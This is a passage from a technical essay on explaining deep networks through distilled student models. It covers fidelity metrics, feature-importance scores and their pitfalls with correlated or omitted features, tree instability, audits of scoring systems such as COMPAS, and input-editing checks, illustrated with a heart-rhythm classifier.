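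In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used a stricter control. They trained a second student in the same way, but on the outputs of a different, independently trained teacher. If both students match the original teacher equally well, distillation has made them better classifiers without making either one a better copy of that teacher. In their image experiments, the second student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as the first student did. A baseline trained on labels can't reveal this, because it doesn't get the general benefit of soft targets. For the heart-rhythm network, this control would require training a second deep network, which takes a lot of compute but is worth doing when the gain over the baseline is small.

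### Low fidelity despite enough capacity

A decision tree that uses fifteen features may match its teacher poorly because the tree is too simple. To study other causes, Stanton and colleagues distilled networks into students with the same architecture, which could in principle match their teachers perfectly. They trained the students on the teachers' outputs alone.

On an easy task, a student given enough examples agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement for a 56-layer network stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added artificial images to the transfer set. For 50-layer networks on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, agreement was 85.5%.

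The student and teacher agreed on 86.5% of film reviews, a task with two classes. The teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and the student on 80.4%, so two models with those accuracies and independent errors would agree on about 68%. A model trained on the labels would probably agree with the teacher more often than that, but the study's table doesn't include one for the reviews.

The researchers tested several explanations for the mismatch. Neither making the student larger than the teacher nor using more varied training images helped much. The main problem was that the students didn't match their teachers even on the data used for distillation. A 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

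To find out why, Stanton and colleagues started students from mixtures of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training ended at a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but at 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So a good solution existed, but training from random weights didn't reach it.

A linear student trained by least squares can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but a greedily grown tree can miss a good tree of the same size. For both, it is useful to compare how well the student matches the teacher on the transfer set and on held-out data. If the heart-rhythm tree doesn't match the teacher on the transfer set it was trained on, the problem is in the features, the kind of student or the fitting. If it matches there but not on held-out traces, it has probably memorised noise or was trained on too few examples.

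Higher fidelity didn't always mean higher accuracy in these experiments. When teacher and student had the same architecture, the student was often more accurate, which is possible only if it doesn't copy the teacher exactly. In another test, Stanton and colleagues trained teachers on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students distilled on the other half matched their teachers better but classified less accurately than students distilled on the teachers' half. This is another reason to prefer new examples when the student is meant to explain the teacher.

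### What distillation adds beyond the controls

To isolate the teacher's influence, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models and compared distilled students with two controls. One learned only from the true labels. The other used the distillation objective, but its targets gave every class the same probability and so contained no information from the teacher. The table shows top-class agreement with one teacher per task. The distilled students put 90% of the weight on the teacher's outputs and 10% on the labels. The uniform-target column gives the best of three settings.

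| Task and student | Labels only | Uniform targets | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, same size as teacher | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 200-class photographs, same size | 84.7% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| 200-class photographs, smaller student | 50.2% | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| 200-class photographs, same size, augmented teacher | 80.4% | 80.5% | 86.4% |
| Spoken commands, same size | 85.6% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
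| Shakespeare text, same size | 75.4% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Shakespeare text, smaller student | 74.8% | 74.8% | 78.6% |

On house numbers, the distilled student agreed with the teacher 95.8% of the time, but so did a control trained on targets that contained no information from the teacher. The student's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the teacher was much lower than the control's (0.022 against 0.053), but only slightly lower than that of the network trained on labels (0.025).

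The teacher's fit to its training data explains much of the pattern. The ordinary teacher for the 200-class photographs got 99.98% of its training images right with very high confidence, so its outputs on them added little to the labels. The augmented teacher, trained on randomly distorted images, got only 84% of them right. Its outputs added more information to the labels, and distillation raised agreement by six points.

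Wherever distillation clearly raised the student's agreement with the teacher, the increase was mostly on inputs the teacher got wrong. On the Shakespeare text, where the models predicted the next character, agreement rose by up to 10 points when the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 points when it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation favours the transfer of errors, which they consider a safety concern.

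The comparison in percentage points exaggerates the effect, because controls already agree with the teacher on most of the cases it gets right. The student in the 95% example closed half of the gap on both groups of traces, which raised its agreement by 5 points where the teacher was right and by 45 where it was wrong. A student that copies everything equally well would therefore still show the asymmetry. Copied errors are the best evidence that a student meant to explain the teacher has learned from it, though they may be dangerous in a model that people will use.

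#### The size of the transfer set

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of training examples and measured how much higher each distilled student's fidelity was than that of a student trained on labels with the same data. Students that gained more fidelity also gained more accuracy. The paper therefore revises the conclusion of Stanton and colleagues, suggesting that matching the teacher may drive the improvement on small datasets, although fidelity never reached 100%.

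Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, the label-trained student classified 35.4% of test images correctly and the distilled student 60.8%. A network trained on all the labels reached 74.4%, so the teacher was presumably about that accurate. Two models must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ, so the label-trained student could agree with the teacher on at most 61% of images, and the distilled student on at most 86%. Any method that improved accuracy this much would probably have raised agreement too. Comparison with Stanton and colleagues' second student, distilled from another teacher, would help separate the effect of higher accuracy from the effect of learning from this particular teacher.

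The study also shows that a gain in fidelity is hard to interpret unless the size of the transfer set is reported. Distillation raised accuracy by 25 points with 10% of the images but by only 2 points with all of them, mainly because the student trained on labels improved. An analyst with few labelled traces will have a weak baseline, so even a mediocre distilled student will look good by comparison.

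#### Right answers by other routes

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled language models from 2024 into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the smallest student's average score in mathematics by about 10%. But on the mathematical tasks, a student's performance did not correlate significantly with how often it gave the same final answer as its teacher.

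Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of students and teachers using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. Some students performed well despite low overlap with their teachers. Two correct solutions can use different words, so low overlap is weak evidence that the reasoning differed. The written reasoning also does not necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer.

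A more direct comparison is to change part of the input and check whether both models react alike. Hewa Dehigahawattage, Nandakishor and Palaniswami (2026) did this in *Learning to Reason* with networks that classify time series. They replaced a stretch of each series with the same stretch from an example of another class and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Students trained both to classify correctly and to match the teacher's changes agreed with the teacher more often, and their maps of which moments mattered were more like the teacher's. An analyst could compare the heart-rhythm tree with its teacher in the same way.

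### Familiar and new data

A student can match its teacher almost perfectly on held-out data and still diverge from it when the data change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets of 20 types, such as "([]{})", and tested whether the networks could predict the right closing bracket. A transformer's attention layers determine which earlier symbols influence the current prediction by comparing lists of numbers that represent the symbols.

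The researchers simplified one attention layer by keeping only the directions of greatest variation across 1,000 training strings. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

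Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified layer preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings. A simplification fitted to familiar data can discard information that hardly varies in that data but is essential for other inputs.

In another test, they forced the layer to attend only to the single highest-scoring symbol. This simplified network closely matched the original on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, so someone who studied only the simplified network would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

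They found a similar gap in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was predicting characters in a name repeated from earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified one important component, predictions matched on 75% of these characters in Java and on as few as 61% in other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, so not every change in the data exposes a gap.

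These were small networks, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. A tree on hand-crafted features shares no components with its teacher, so there is even less reason to expect it to match the teacher on new data. For example, a tree that uses only pNN50 can match a teacher that responds only to P-waves until the data include patients with frequent extra beats. These patients have an irregular rhythm but most of their P-waves are present, so the two models will give different answers. Testing fidelity on such patients can reveal that the tree relies on the wrong feature, which a test on a random held-out sample would miss.

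### What to report

At a minimum, a study that interprets a student should give the following figures:

1. Top-class agreement with the teacher on held-out data, for the student, the label-trained baseline and a rule that always gives the teacher's most common answer.
2. The same agreement split by whether the teacher was right or wrong, with the number of cases in each group.
3. One measure that uses the full outputs, such as KL divergence or $R^2$ on logits with the mean removed, for both the student and the baseline.
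4. Agreement on the transfer set itself and on at least one set from a different source, such as another hospital.
5. The size of the transfer set, and how much the results vary when the analyst repeats the training with different samples.

The accuracies of all three models belong beside these figures, because they limit how much any two of the models can agree.

No universal threshold separates faithful students from unfaithful ones. In the experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, 95.8% agreement with the teacher on house numbers was only 0.3 points above the label-trained control, while 81.8% on Shakespeare was 6.4 points above it. The Shakespeare result is much better evidence that the student learned from its teacher. A threshold on the gain over the control would not work either, because the possible gain depends on how high the control's agreement already is. People can also deliberately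 build students that match a model closely and still misrepresent which features it uses.

How closely the student must match the teacher depends on the claim the analyst wants to make. If the teacher's answer depends on recorder hum in only 2% of traces, a student that ignores hum can still agree with the teacher on 98% of them. To support a claim about hum, the analyst has to measure agreement on that 2%.

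## Reading important features from the student

One student can yield several rankings of its features, because "importance" has several definitions. Five of them are common:

| Score | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | weight times the feature's standard deviation | how far a linear student's output moves for a typical change in the feature, with the others fixed |
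| Split gain | total error removed by all splits on the feature | how much the feature helped while the tree was growing |
| Permutation loss | rise in error after shuffling the feature's values across examples | how much the finished student depends on the feature |
| Shapley value | average change in output when the feature's value becomes known | the feature's share of one particular output |
| Curve range | highest minus lowest point of the feature's curve | the largest effect the feature can have in an additive student |

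Suppose a linear student's logit for atrial fibrillation rises by 5 when a trace contains recorder hum, which 1% of traces do. It also rises by 1 for each standard deviation of pNN50, which varies over about four standard deviations. Hum ranks first by range, because it can change the logit by 5, while pNN50 can change it by about 4. But a feature present in 1% of traces has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so hum's standardised coefficient is 0.5, half that of pNN50. The range is more useful for finding rare errors, because the standardised coefficient mostly reflects ordinary traces.

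For permutation loss, the analyst also has to choose what counts as an error. Leo Breiman's original version from 2001 compares the model's outputs with the true labels. To explain a teacher, one should compare them with the teacher's outputs $t_i$:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(t_i, f(x_i^{(j)})\big) - L\big(t_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the student, $L$ is the error, and $x_i^{(j)}$ is example $i$ with its value of feature $j$ replaced by another example's. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that for a linear model fitted by least squares, this importance averages $2w_j^2$ times the feature's variance, however strongly the features are correlated. The result is 2 for pNN50 and about 0.5 for hum. If hum is unrelated to the true diagnosis and the other features, measuring error against the labels would give it an importance near zero, because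 shuffling hum only moves the student's errors from some traces to others. The analyst would then miss the error that the student copied from the teacher.

Split gain is biased towards features with many possible cut-offs, since each cut-off is another chance to fit noise. This bias benefits pNN50, which has hundreds of possible cut-offs, over hum, which has only one.

The Shapley value comes from game theory. If $F(S)$ is the student's average output when only the features in $S$ are known, and there are $p$ features, then

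$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{j\}) - F(S)\big]$$

For a linear student with independent features, the Shapley value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) uses a simpler score for single patients, the weight times the patient's value. Features can be ranked for the whole dataset by averaging their absolute Shapley values over all examples.

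### When the list leaves out the teacher's feature

All five scores describe the student. They can be exactly right about the student and wrong about the teacher, most obviously when the teacher uses a feature that the analyst did not list. Let the teacher's output be

$$T = a\,u + b\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. For example, $u$ could be pNN50 and $v$ the degree to which P-waves are missing. If the student is linear and receives only $u$, its slope is

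$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(au+bv,\;u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)} = a + br$$

and the share of the teacher's variance that it explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{(a+br)^2}{a^2+b^2+2abr}$$

The slope combines the teacher's own use of $u$ with the part of $v$ that $u$ can stand in for. At $r = 0.9$ this can go wrong in three ways:

| Teacher's weight on $u$ | Teacher's weight on $v$ | Student's slope | Variance explained |
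|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 81% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 46% |
| −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, the teacher's output doesn't depend on $u$, yet the student assigns $u$ all the importance and explains 81% of the variance. In the second, the teacher's output falls when $u$ rises and $v$ stays fixed, but the student's output rises with $u$. In the third, the teacher's output depends on $u$ almost as much as on $v$, but the student assigns $u$ no importance.

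Top-class agreement also looks good in the first case. If the features are normally distributed and both models predict atrial fibrillation whenever their output is positive, they agree on 86% of traces. At a correlation of 0.99, the student would explain 98% of the variance.

More data can't correct the slope, because it converges to $a + br$ instead of $a$. With 10,000 traces, the 95% confidence interval in the first case runs from about 0.89 to 0.91, while the teacher's true weight on $u$ is 0. The unexplained part of the output, $b(v - ru)$, is uncorrelated with $u$, so it looks like noise to anyone who has only $u$. The analyst needs traces in which $u$ and $v$ don't vary together, or an intervention on the network, to expose the error.

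### Dividing credit among correlated features

Listing both features helps, but the student may still divide the credit wrongly. Suppose again that the teacher's output is exactly $v$ and the correlation is 0.9. The division then depends on the kind of student:

| Student | Credit to $u$, which the teacher ignores | Credit to $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 1 |
| Least squares plus a penalty on squared weights | 0.28 | 0.37 |
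| Least squares, with $v$ measured imprecisely | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| First split in a random forest | 45% | 55% |

Least squares recovers the teacher's weights because the teacher is linear in the listed features. Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared weights to the error, and this penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over both features. The lasso, which penalizes absolute weights, keeps only $v$ in this example. But when two features predict about equally well, the lasso tends to drop one of them, and chance can determine which.

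In the third row, the software measures $v$ with random error, so the listed feature has a correlation of only 0.85 with the quantity the teacher uses. The student then puts more weight on the feature the teacher ignores than on the one it uses, even without a penalty. This problem is specific to hand-crafted features, since the teacher may extract the same property more precisely from the raw signal. P-waves are small and easily lost in noise, so an ECG student probably puts too much weight on the spacing of the beats.

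In a random forest, each split considers only a random subset of the features. If $u$ and $v$ are normally distributed and the first split considers only one of them, splitting on $v$ removes 64% of the variance and splitting on $u$ removes 52%, so $u$ gets 45% of the credit at that level. A single greedy tree would split on $v$ here, but it would split on $u$ if $v$ were measured as poorly as in the third row.

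Shapley values depend on how one fills in the unknown features. For a student that outputs exactly $v$, $u$ gets a Shapley value of 0 if the missing values are drawn at random from the whole dataset. If the draws preserve the correlation between $u$ and $v$, $u$ gets $0.45u$, because knowing $u$ helps predict $v$. The first value shows what the student computes, while the second also reflects how its inputs are related.

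#### Shuffling creates impossible examples

Shuffling one of two correlated features can produce combinations that never occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of shuffling pregnancy status in data that also records gender, which produces pregnant men. A flexible model still gives an output for such cases, but no training data constrained that output.

In one simulation, nine of ten features affected the outcome linearly, and two of the nine had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Permutation importance computed on random forests and small neural networks ranked these two above three uncorrelated features with the same true weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. With linear models, the ranking was correct. Permutation made the forests and networks extrapolate to combinations of feature values far from their training data, where their outputs changed a lot, and these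 changes were counted as importance.

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) proves a related result for linear regression. If the training set is fixed, a feature that has no effect but is correlated with one that does will keep a non-zero permutation importance, even with unlimited test data. The paper proposes conditional permutation instead, which shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation, retraining without the feature, or distilling the model into a simpler one. Distillation works if the student is linear or additive, but if it is a forest, shuffling its inputs causes the same problem.

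#### Near-duplicates and groups

Correlation can also make features look less important than they are. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that in an additive model with normally distributed features, the permutation importance of two equally predictive features falls as their correlation rises, and that the size of the correlated group matters. If each of $k$ features has covariance $\tau$ with the output and correlation $c$ with the others, least squares gives each a weight of

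$$w = \frac{\tau}{1+(k-1)c}$$

At $c = 0.9$, each of two features keeps 28% of the importance it would have alone, and each of five keeps 5%. An analyst who lists five versions of the same measurement could therefore conclude that the measurement hardly matters. Hooker and Mentch kept the true weights fixed while raising the correlation, whereas here the weights shrink, so the two results don't contradict each other.

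The remedy is to shuffle the group as a block, moving all its values from one example to another. In a linear student, the group's importance is then twice the variance of its combined contribution. For two features with weights of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, each feature scores 0.5 on its own, but the group scores 1.9.

Even importance scores for groups of features depend on which student model is used. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the body mass index of about 2,000 mice from some 10,000 genetic variants, which they grouped into 3,749 genes. At the same threshold, a random-forest student of this network identified 33 important genes and a linear student with a grouped penalty identified 11.

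They also compared boosted trees and a forest as students of a network that classified film reviews from the frequencies of 1,000 words. Both students' word rankings used split gain, but their rank correlation was only 0.38. The boosted trees explained about 80% of the variation in the network's probabilities on new reviews, and the forest only about 40%. The forest gave 918 words an importance of zero, most likely because it fitted the network badly.

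Comparing fidelity won't resolve every such disagreement. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different algorithms for fitting additive models can produce equally accurate models with contradictory curves. Models that used only a few features sometimes missed patterns in the data, including some that matter for rare groups of people.

### How often the structure changes

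A decision tree is especially sensitive to small changes in the data. If two features are almost equally good for the first split, a slightly different transfer set can reverse their order, which changes every split below. Dmitruka and Freivalds show the top three levels of their power-grid tree and describe the model's reasoning as a sequence of checks on busbar configuration. Before applying that description to the teacher, one would want to see the same checks at the top of a retrained tree. Their targets were random draws from the teacher's action probabilities, so a new draw alone could change the top checks.

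Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how often this happens. Their teachers were random forests, not deep networks, but the procedure only needs a model that can be queried. They created new examples by adding small random changes to real ones and asked the teacher for its outputs. At each node, their method does the following:

1. Find the best split on the current examples.
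2. Estimate, for each competing split, the probability that a fresh set of examples would favour it instead.
3. If these probabilities add up to more than 10%, generate more examples and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise make the split and move on to the next node.

The limit was 500,000 examples per split. For comparison, they also trained trees on a fixed set of synthetic examples nine times the size of the original training data. They distilled the same forest 100 times with each method and counted the distinct trees, treating two trees as different if any feature or cut-off differed.

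| Dataset | Different trees, fixed set | Different trees, adaptive set | Runs giving the most common adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Climate simulations | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Abalone age | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| White wine quality | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Red wine quality | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Car ratings | 70 | 41 | 13 |

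With a fixed set of examples, almost every run produced a new tree, but both kinds of tree agreed with the forest about equally often, on roughly 80% of cases or more, so a fidelity score would not have revealed the instability. The method also took a lot of computation. In a simulation with only five features, Zhou and colleagues had to raise the limit to a million examples per split before all 100 runs gave the same tree.

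#### Comparing whole students

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare complete students instead of single splits, so their method also works for rule lists and formulas. They generate many candidates, group those with the same structure, and take the best from each group. If the best candidate's average error is lower than a rival's by $d$, and the difference in error on single examples has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the number of queries needed to separate them reliably is

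$$n > \frac{2 Z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

$Z_\alpha$ is 1.64 for a 5% risk of making a different choice on a repeat run. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a gap of $d = 0.01$, the method needs about 13,500 queries, and halving $d$ quadruples that number. It needs more when there are many competing candidates, because the risks from each comparison add up.

The teachers were again random forests, one trained on mammography findings and the other on measurements of cell nuclei from breast tissue. The table shows how many of 100 runs produced the most common structure, first with 1,000 queries and then with as many as the test required, up to 100,000. A structure is the arrangement of features, ignoring their cut-offs.

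| Student | Mammography, 1,000 | Mammography, up to 100,000 | Cell nuclei, 1,000 | Cell nuclei, up to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with three levels | 44 | 100 | 11 | 94 |
| Rule list | 21 | 94 | 33 | 100 |
| Formula | 66 | 83 | 48 | 95 |

With 1,000 queries, the mammography tree tested first for an irregular tumour shape in at least 64 runs and for a well-defined margin in at least 27. A radiologist shown one of these trees could therefore have concluded that either feature was the teacher's "main" one. The rule list that was most common with 1,000 queries appeared in only one run after stabilisation, so even the most common result from small samples can be wrong.

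Adding queries stops helping for larger trees, because the number of nearly equivalent structures grows too quickly. On the cell data, the method brought no visible improvement for trees with up to seven levels. The older approximation-tree method did worse on the same data even with three levels, where its most common structure appeared in 14 runs. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its split-by-split tests control the overall risk less well.

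A student can also be reproducible but wrong about the teacher. In the cell data, 94 of the stabilised trees began with the nucleus's largest radius and the other six with its largest perimeter. Radius and perimeter are nearly the same measurement, so this is little evidence of which one the teacher relies on. Similarly, a student that receives only $u$ will reproduce its slope of 0.9 perfectly with enough queries. Neither study examined the effect of retraining the teacher, which could change the tree again.

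For the heart-rhythm network, an analyst would need tens of thousands of real or altered traces.

### Comparing the student with a model of the outcomes

Sometimes the analyst can't query the teacher. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) studied scoring systems using only a table of some features of each person, the system's score and the later outcome. They trained two additive models with some pairwise terms on the same people and features. The student learned to predict the system's scores, while a label-trained baseline, used to interpret the student, learned to predict the actual outcomes.

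For each feature, the researchers subtracted the baseline's curve from the student's. A positive difference at a given value of the feature means the system assigns more risk to that value than the outcomes support. The curves can be compared this way only if they are on the same scale. In the Chicago police data, for example, actual risk hardly rose with the score up to 350 and then rose steeply, so they first transformed the score so that it was linear in the log-odds of the outcome.

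They estimated error bars by retraining both models on many resamples of the data. Because the two models share each resample, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of the difference at a given feature value is

$$\mathrm{Var}(h^{S}-h^{O}) = \mathrm{Var}(h^{S}) + \mathrm{Var}(h^{O}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h^{S},h^{O})$$

where $h^S$ is the student's curve and $h^O$ the baseline's. The intervals apply to one point of a curve at a time, such as age 50, not to the whole curve.

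#### Two systems with known inputs

Two of the four systems allowed a check of the student's results. The first was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for sights or sounds of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the student recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of 0.

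The second was the Chicago score, which estimates a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said it used eight of the sixteen features in the data, and that race and sex were not among them. The student's curves were flat for all eight unused features, while the baseline's were not. So those features did help predict shootings, but the student correctly showed that the score did not depend on them.

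Both successes came under favourable conditions. The data included every feature the systems used, so the omitted-feature error could not arise, and the New York formula was itself additive. Neither system was known to be a deep network.

#### COMPAS and Lending Club

COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The data, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a Florida county, covered fewer than 7,000 people. The student and the baseline agreed closely on the effect of earlier offences, and on age between 20 and 70. They disagreed on several other points:

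- The score student gave 18- and 19-year-olds low risk, while the outcomes suggested that their risk was among the highest.
- It gave African Americans more risk and white people less than the outcomes supported.
- It gave women more risk and men less than the outcomes supported.

Tan and colleagues offer possible explanations, including sparse data, since only 3% of the people were between 18 and 20. COMPAS may also fail to model interactions between youth and other features. Past discrimination may have biased the recorded outcomes, so the baseline is not a neutral standard.

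Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, graded loans with a model whose inputs were also unknown. In the outcome data, having a mortgage raised the risk of default much more in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than in later years. The student showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could mean the lender updated its model slowly.

#### Testing for missing features

If a system uses a feature that is missing from the data but predicts the outcome, both models should make large errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three systems, the interval included zero or came very close.

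COMPAS most likely uses information that ProPublica did not have. The correlation for COMPAS is only weak evidence of this, but the student's errors also support it. The typical error was about 2 points on a 10-point scale, and a random forest did no better, so the additive form was probably not the cause. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of data was probably not the cause either.

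This makes the finding about race harder to interpret. The student's race curve is evidence that COMPAS scores racial groups differently, but it does not show why. The curve may reflect missing features that are correlated with race, so it does not show that COMPAS takes race as an input. Tan and colleagues include protected features on purpose, because a system can treat groups differently without receiving group membership.

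The comparison with the baseline removes the omitted-feature error only in a special case. If the outcomes follow $a'u + b'v$ and both models receive only $u$, the difference between their slopes is

$$(a-a') + (b-b')\,r$$

The missing feature cancels out if the system gives it the same weight as it has in the outcomes. Otherwise, a difference appears in the curve for $u$ even when the system weights $u$ correctly.

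The test also can't detect a missing feature that is unrelated to the outcome. For example, if recorder hum has no connection with the true diagnosis, the student would do badly on traces with hum but the baseline would not, so their errors would not be correlated.

### From a feature back to the raw input

A hand-crafted feature names a property of the whole input, but doctors often want to know which part of a trace produced it. For this they need the feature's formula. If $R_k$ is the length of the $k$-th of $m$ intervals between beats, then

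$$\mathrm{pNN50} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|R_{k+1}-R_k| > 50\text{ ms}\,\big]$$

If five consecutive intervals last 800, 810, 900, 790 and 800 milliseconds, the successive differences are 10, 90, 110 and 10. Two of the four exceed 50 milliseconds, so pNN50 is 50%. Software can trace these two differences back to the intervals of 810, 900 and 790 milliseconds and highlight the four beats that mark them. The voltages between the beats matter only where they affect the detection of a beat.

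Features differ in how precisely they can be traced to parts of the input. A word count can be traced to each occurrence of the word, while a tumour's roundness depends on its entire outline rather than any single pixel. The energy flow polynomials from the jet study are sums over pairs of detector cells, so one can list the pairs that contribute most. For a missing P-wave, one can highlight only the stretch before each beat where the software searched for it.

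For smooth features $\varphi_k$ and a smooth student, the chain rule gives the effect of a single raw value $x_t$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial \varphi_k}\,\frac{\partial \varphi_k}{\partial x_t}$$

This fails for pNN50 and decision trees because both change in jumps, so their derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In these cases, the analyst has to go through the formula step by step, as with the five intervals.

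The analyst also has to do this separately for each trace. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues point out that their overall importance score only makes sense if an input means the same thing in every example. A word's frequency meets this condition, but the 2,000th voltage may fall on a P-wave in one trace and between two beats in the next. The resulting map shows where the software calculated the feature, but the teacher may have relied on something else, there or elsewhere.

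### A procedure for reading importance

The following procedure takes these problems into account:

1. Choose a score that fits the purpose, such as the curve range for rare errors or permutation loss for overall dependence. Measure errors against the teacher's outputs on held-out examples.
2. Group correlated features before looking at any ranking, and score each group as a block. For the ECG features, the natural groups are beat spacing and P-waves. Report the correlation between groups as well, since credit can move between them too.
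3. Retrain the student on many resamples, drawing whole patients instead of single traces. Report an interval for each group's importance and how often each group ranks first.
4. For trees, also report how similar the retrained versions are. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) does this with 20 runs and a weighted Jaccard similarity, which counts features near the root more heavily. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights of feature $j$ in two trees, the usual form is $\sum_j \min(a_j,b_j) / \sum_j \max(a_j,b_j)$, which is 1 for identical weights and 0 if the trees share no features.
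5. If the ranking keeps changing, query the teacher on more examples or make the student smaller. If it still changes, report a tie.
6. Train the label-trained baseline on the same resamples, and report the difference between the two models with its own interval.
7. Look for missing features by correlating the two models' errors and by training a more flexible student, such as a forest, on the same list. If the forest also matches the teacher poorly, the list is probably incomplete.

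The intervals from step 3 cover only sampling uncertainty, not the error from a missing or badly measured feature. In the example with $u$ and $v$, that error was about a hundred times the interval's half-width. If beat spacing ranks first in every resample, the analyst can report that it predicts the network's output better than the other listed groups do, but needs an intervention to say that the network uses it.

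## Checking the findings on the deep network itself

An importance score from the student is a hypothesis about the teacher. If pNN50 ranks first in the heart-rhythm tree, the hypothesis is that changing only the spacing of the beats would change the network's output. An analyst can test this by editing traces and running the network on them, by training a new network that can't use the feature, or by looking for the feature in the network's activations. Editing traces is the most direct test because the hypothesis is about what happens when the input changes.

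### Editing the input

To test beat spacing, the analyst can do the following:

1. Lengthen or shorten the flat stretch between the end of one beat and the next P-wave until the beats have the desired spacing.
2. Recompute all fifteen features from the edited trace, to see what else changed.
3. Run the teacher on both versions and record the change in its logit.
4. Compare this with the change in the student's output.
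5. Repeat with a sham edit, which cuts and rejoins the trace in the same places but keeps the spacing.

If $x$ is the original trace and $x'$ the edited one, step 4 compares

$$\Delta_T = z(x') - z(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_S = g(u(x')) - g(u(x))$$

If $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_T$ are similar across many traces, the student correctly captures the feature's effect on the teacher, at least for edits of this size. If the student has a slope of 0.9 on a feature that the teacher does not use, as in the omitted-feature example, raising the feature by one standard deviation gives a $\Delta_S$ of 0.9 and a $\Delta_T$ of 0. The sham edit shows how much of $\Delta_T$ comes from the cutting itself.

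#### When a feature can change alone

Stretching the flat parts leaves the P-waves unchanged, so the analyst can change the two groups of features separately. Changing one spacing feature without the others is harder. For example, intervals of 800, 810, 900, 790 and 800 milliseconds have a pNN50 of 50%. Reordering them as 790, 800, 800, 810 and 900 lowers pNN50 to 25% without changing the median, standard deviation, minimum or maximum. But it also lowers pNN20, which counts differences above 20 milliseconds, from 50% to 25%.

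A test can isolate pNN50 by using its 50-millisecond cut-off. If the intervals alternate between 800 and 851 milliseconds, pNN50 is 100%, and if they alternate between 800 and 849, it is 0%. A tree that splits on pNN50 may give these two traces different diagnoses. The network is unlikely to, because Beer and colleagues gave it 90 samples per second, so neighbouring samples are 11 milliseconds apart. If the network gave both traces the same diagnosis, that would suggest that it responds to irregularity in general, and that pNN50 is only a convenient measure of it.

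Some features can't be changed alone. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a queen in an absolute pin, meaning that moving it would expose its own king to check. Moving the queen to save it from capture would therefore also change whether the king is in check, along with many other features of the position.

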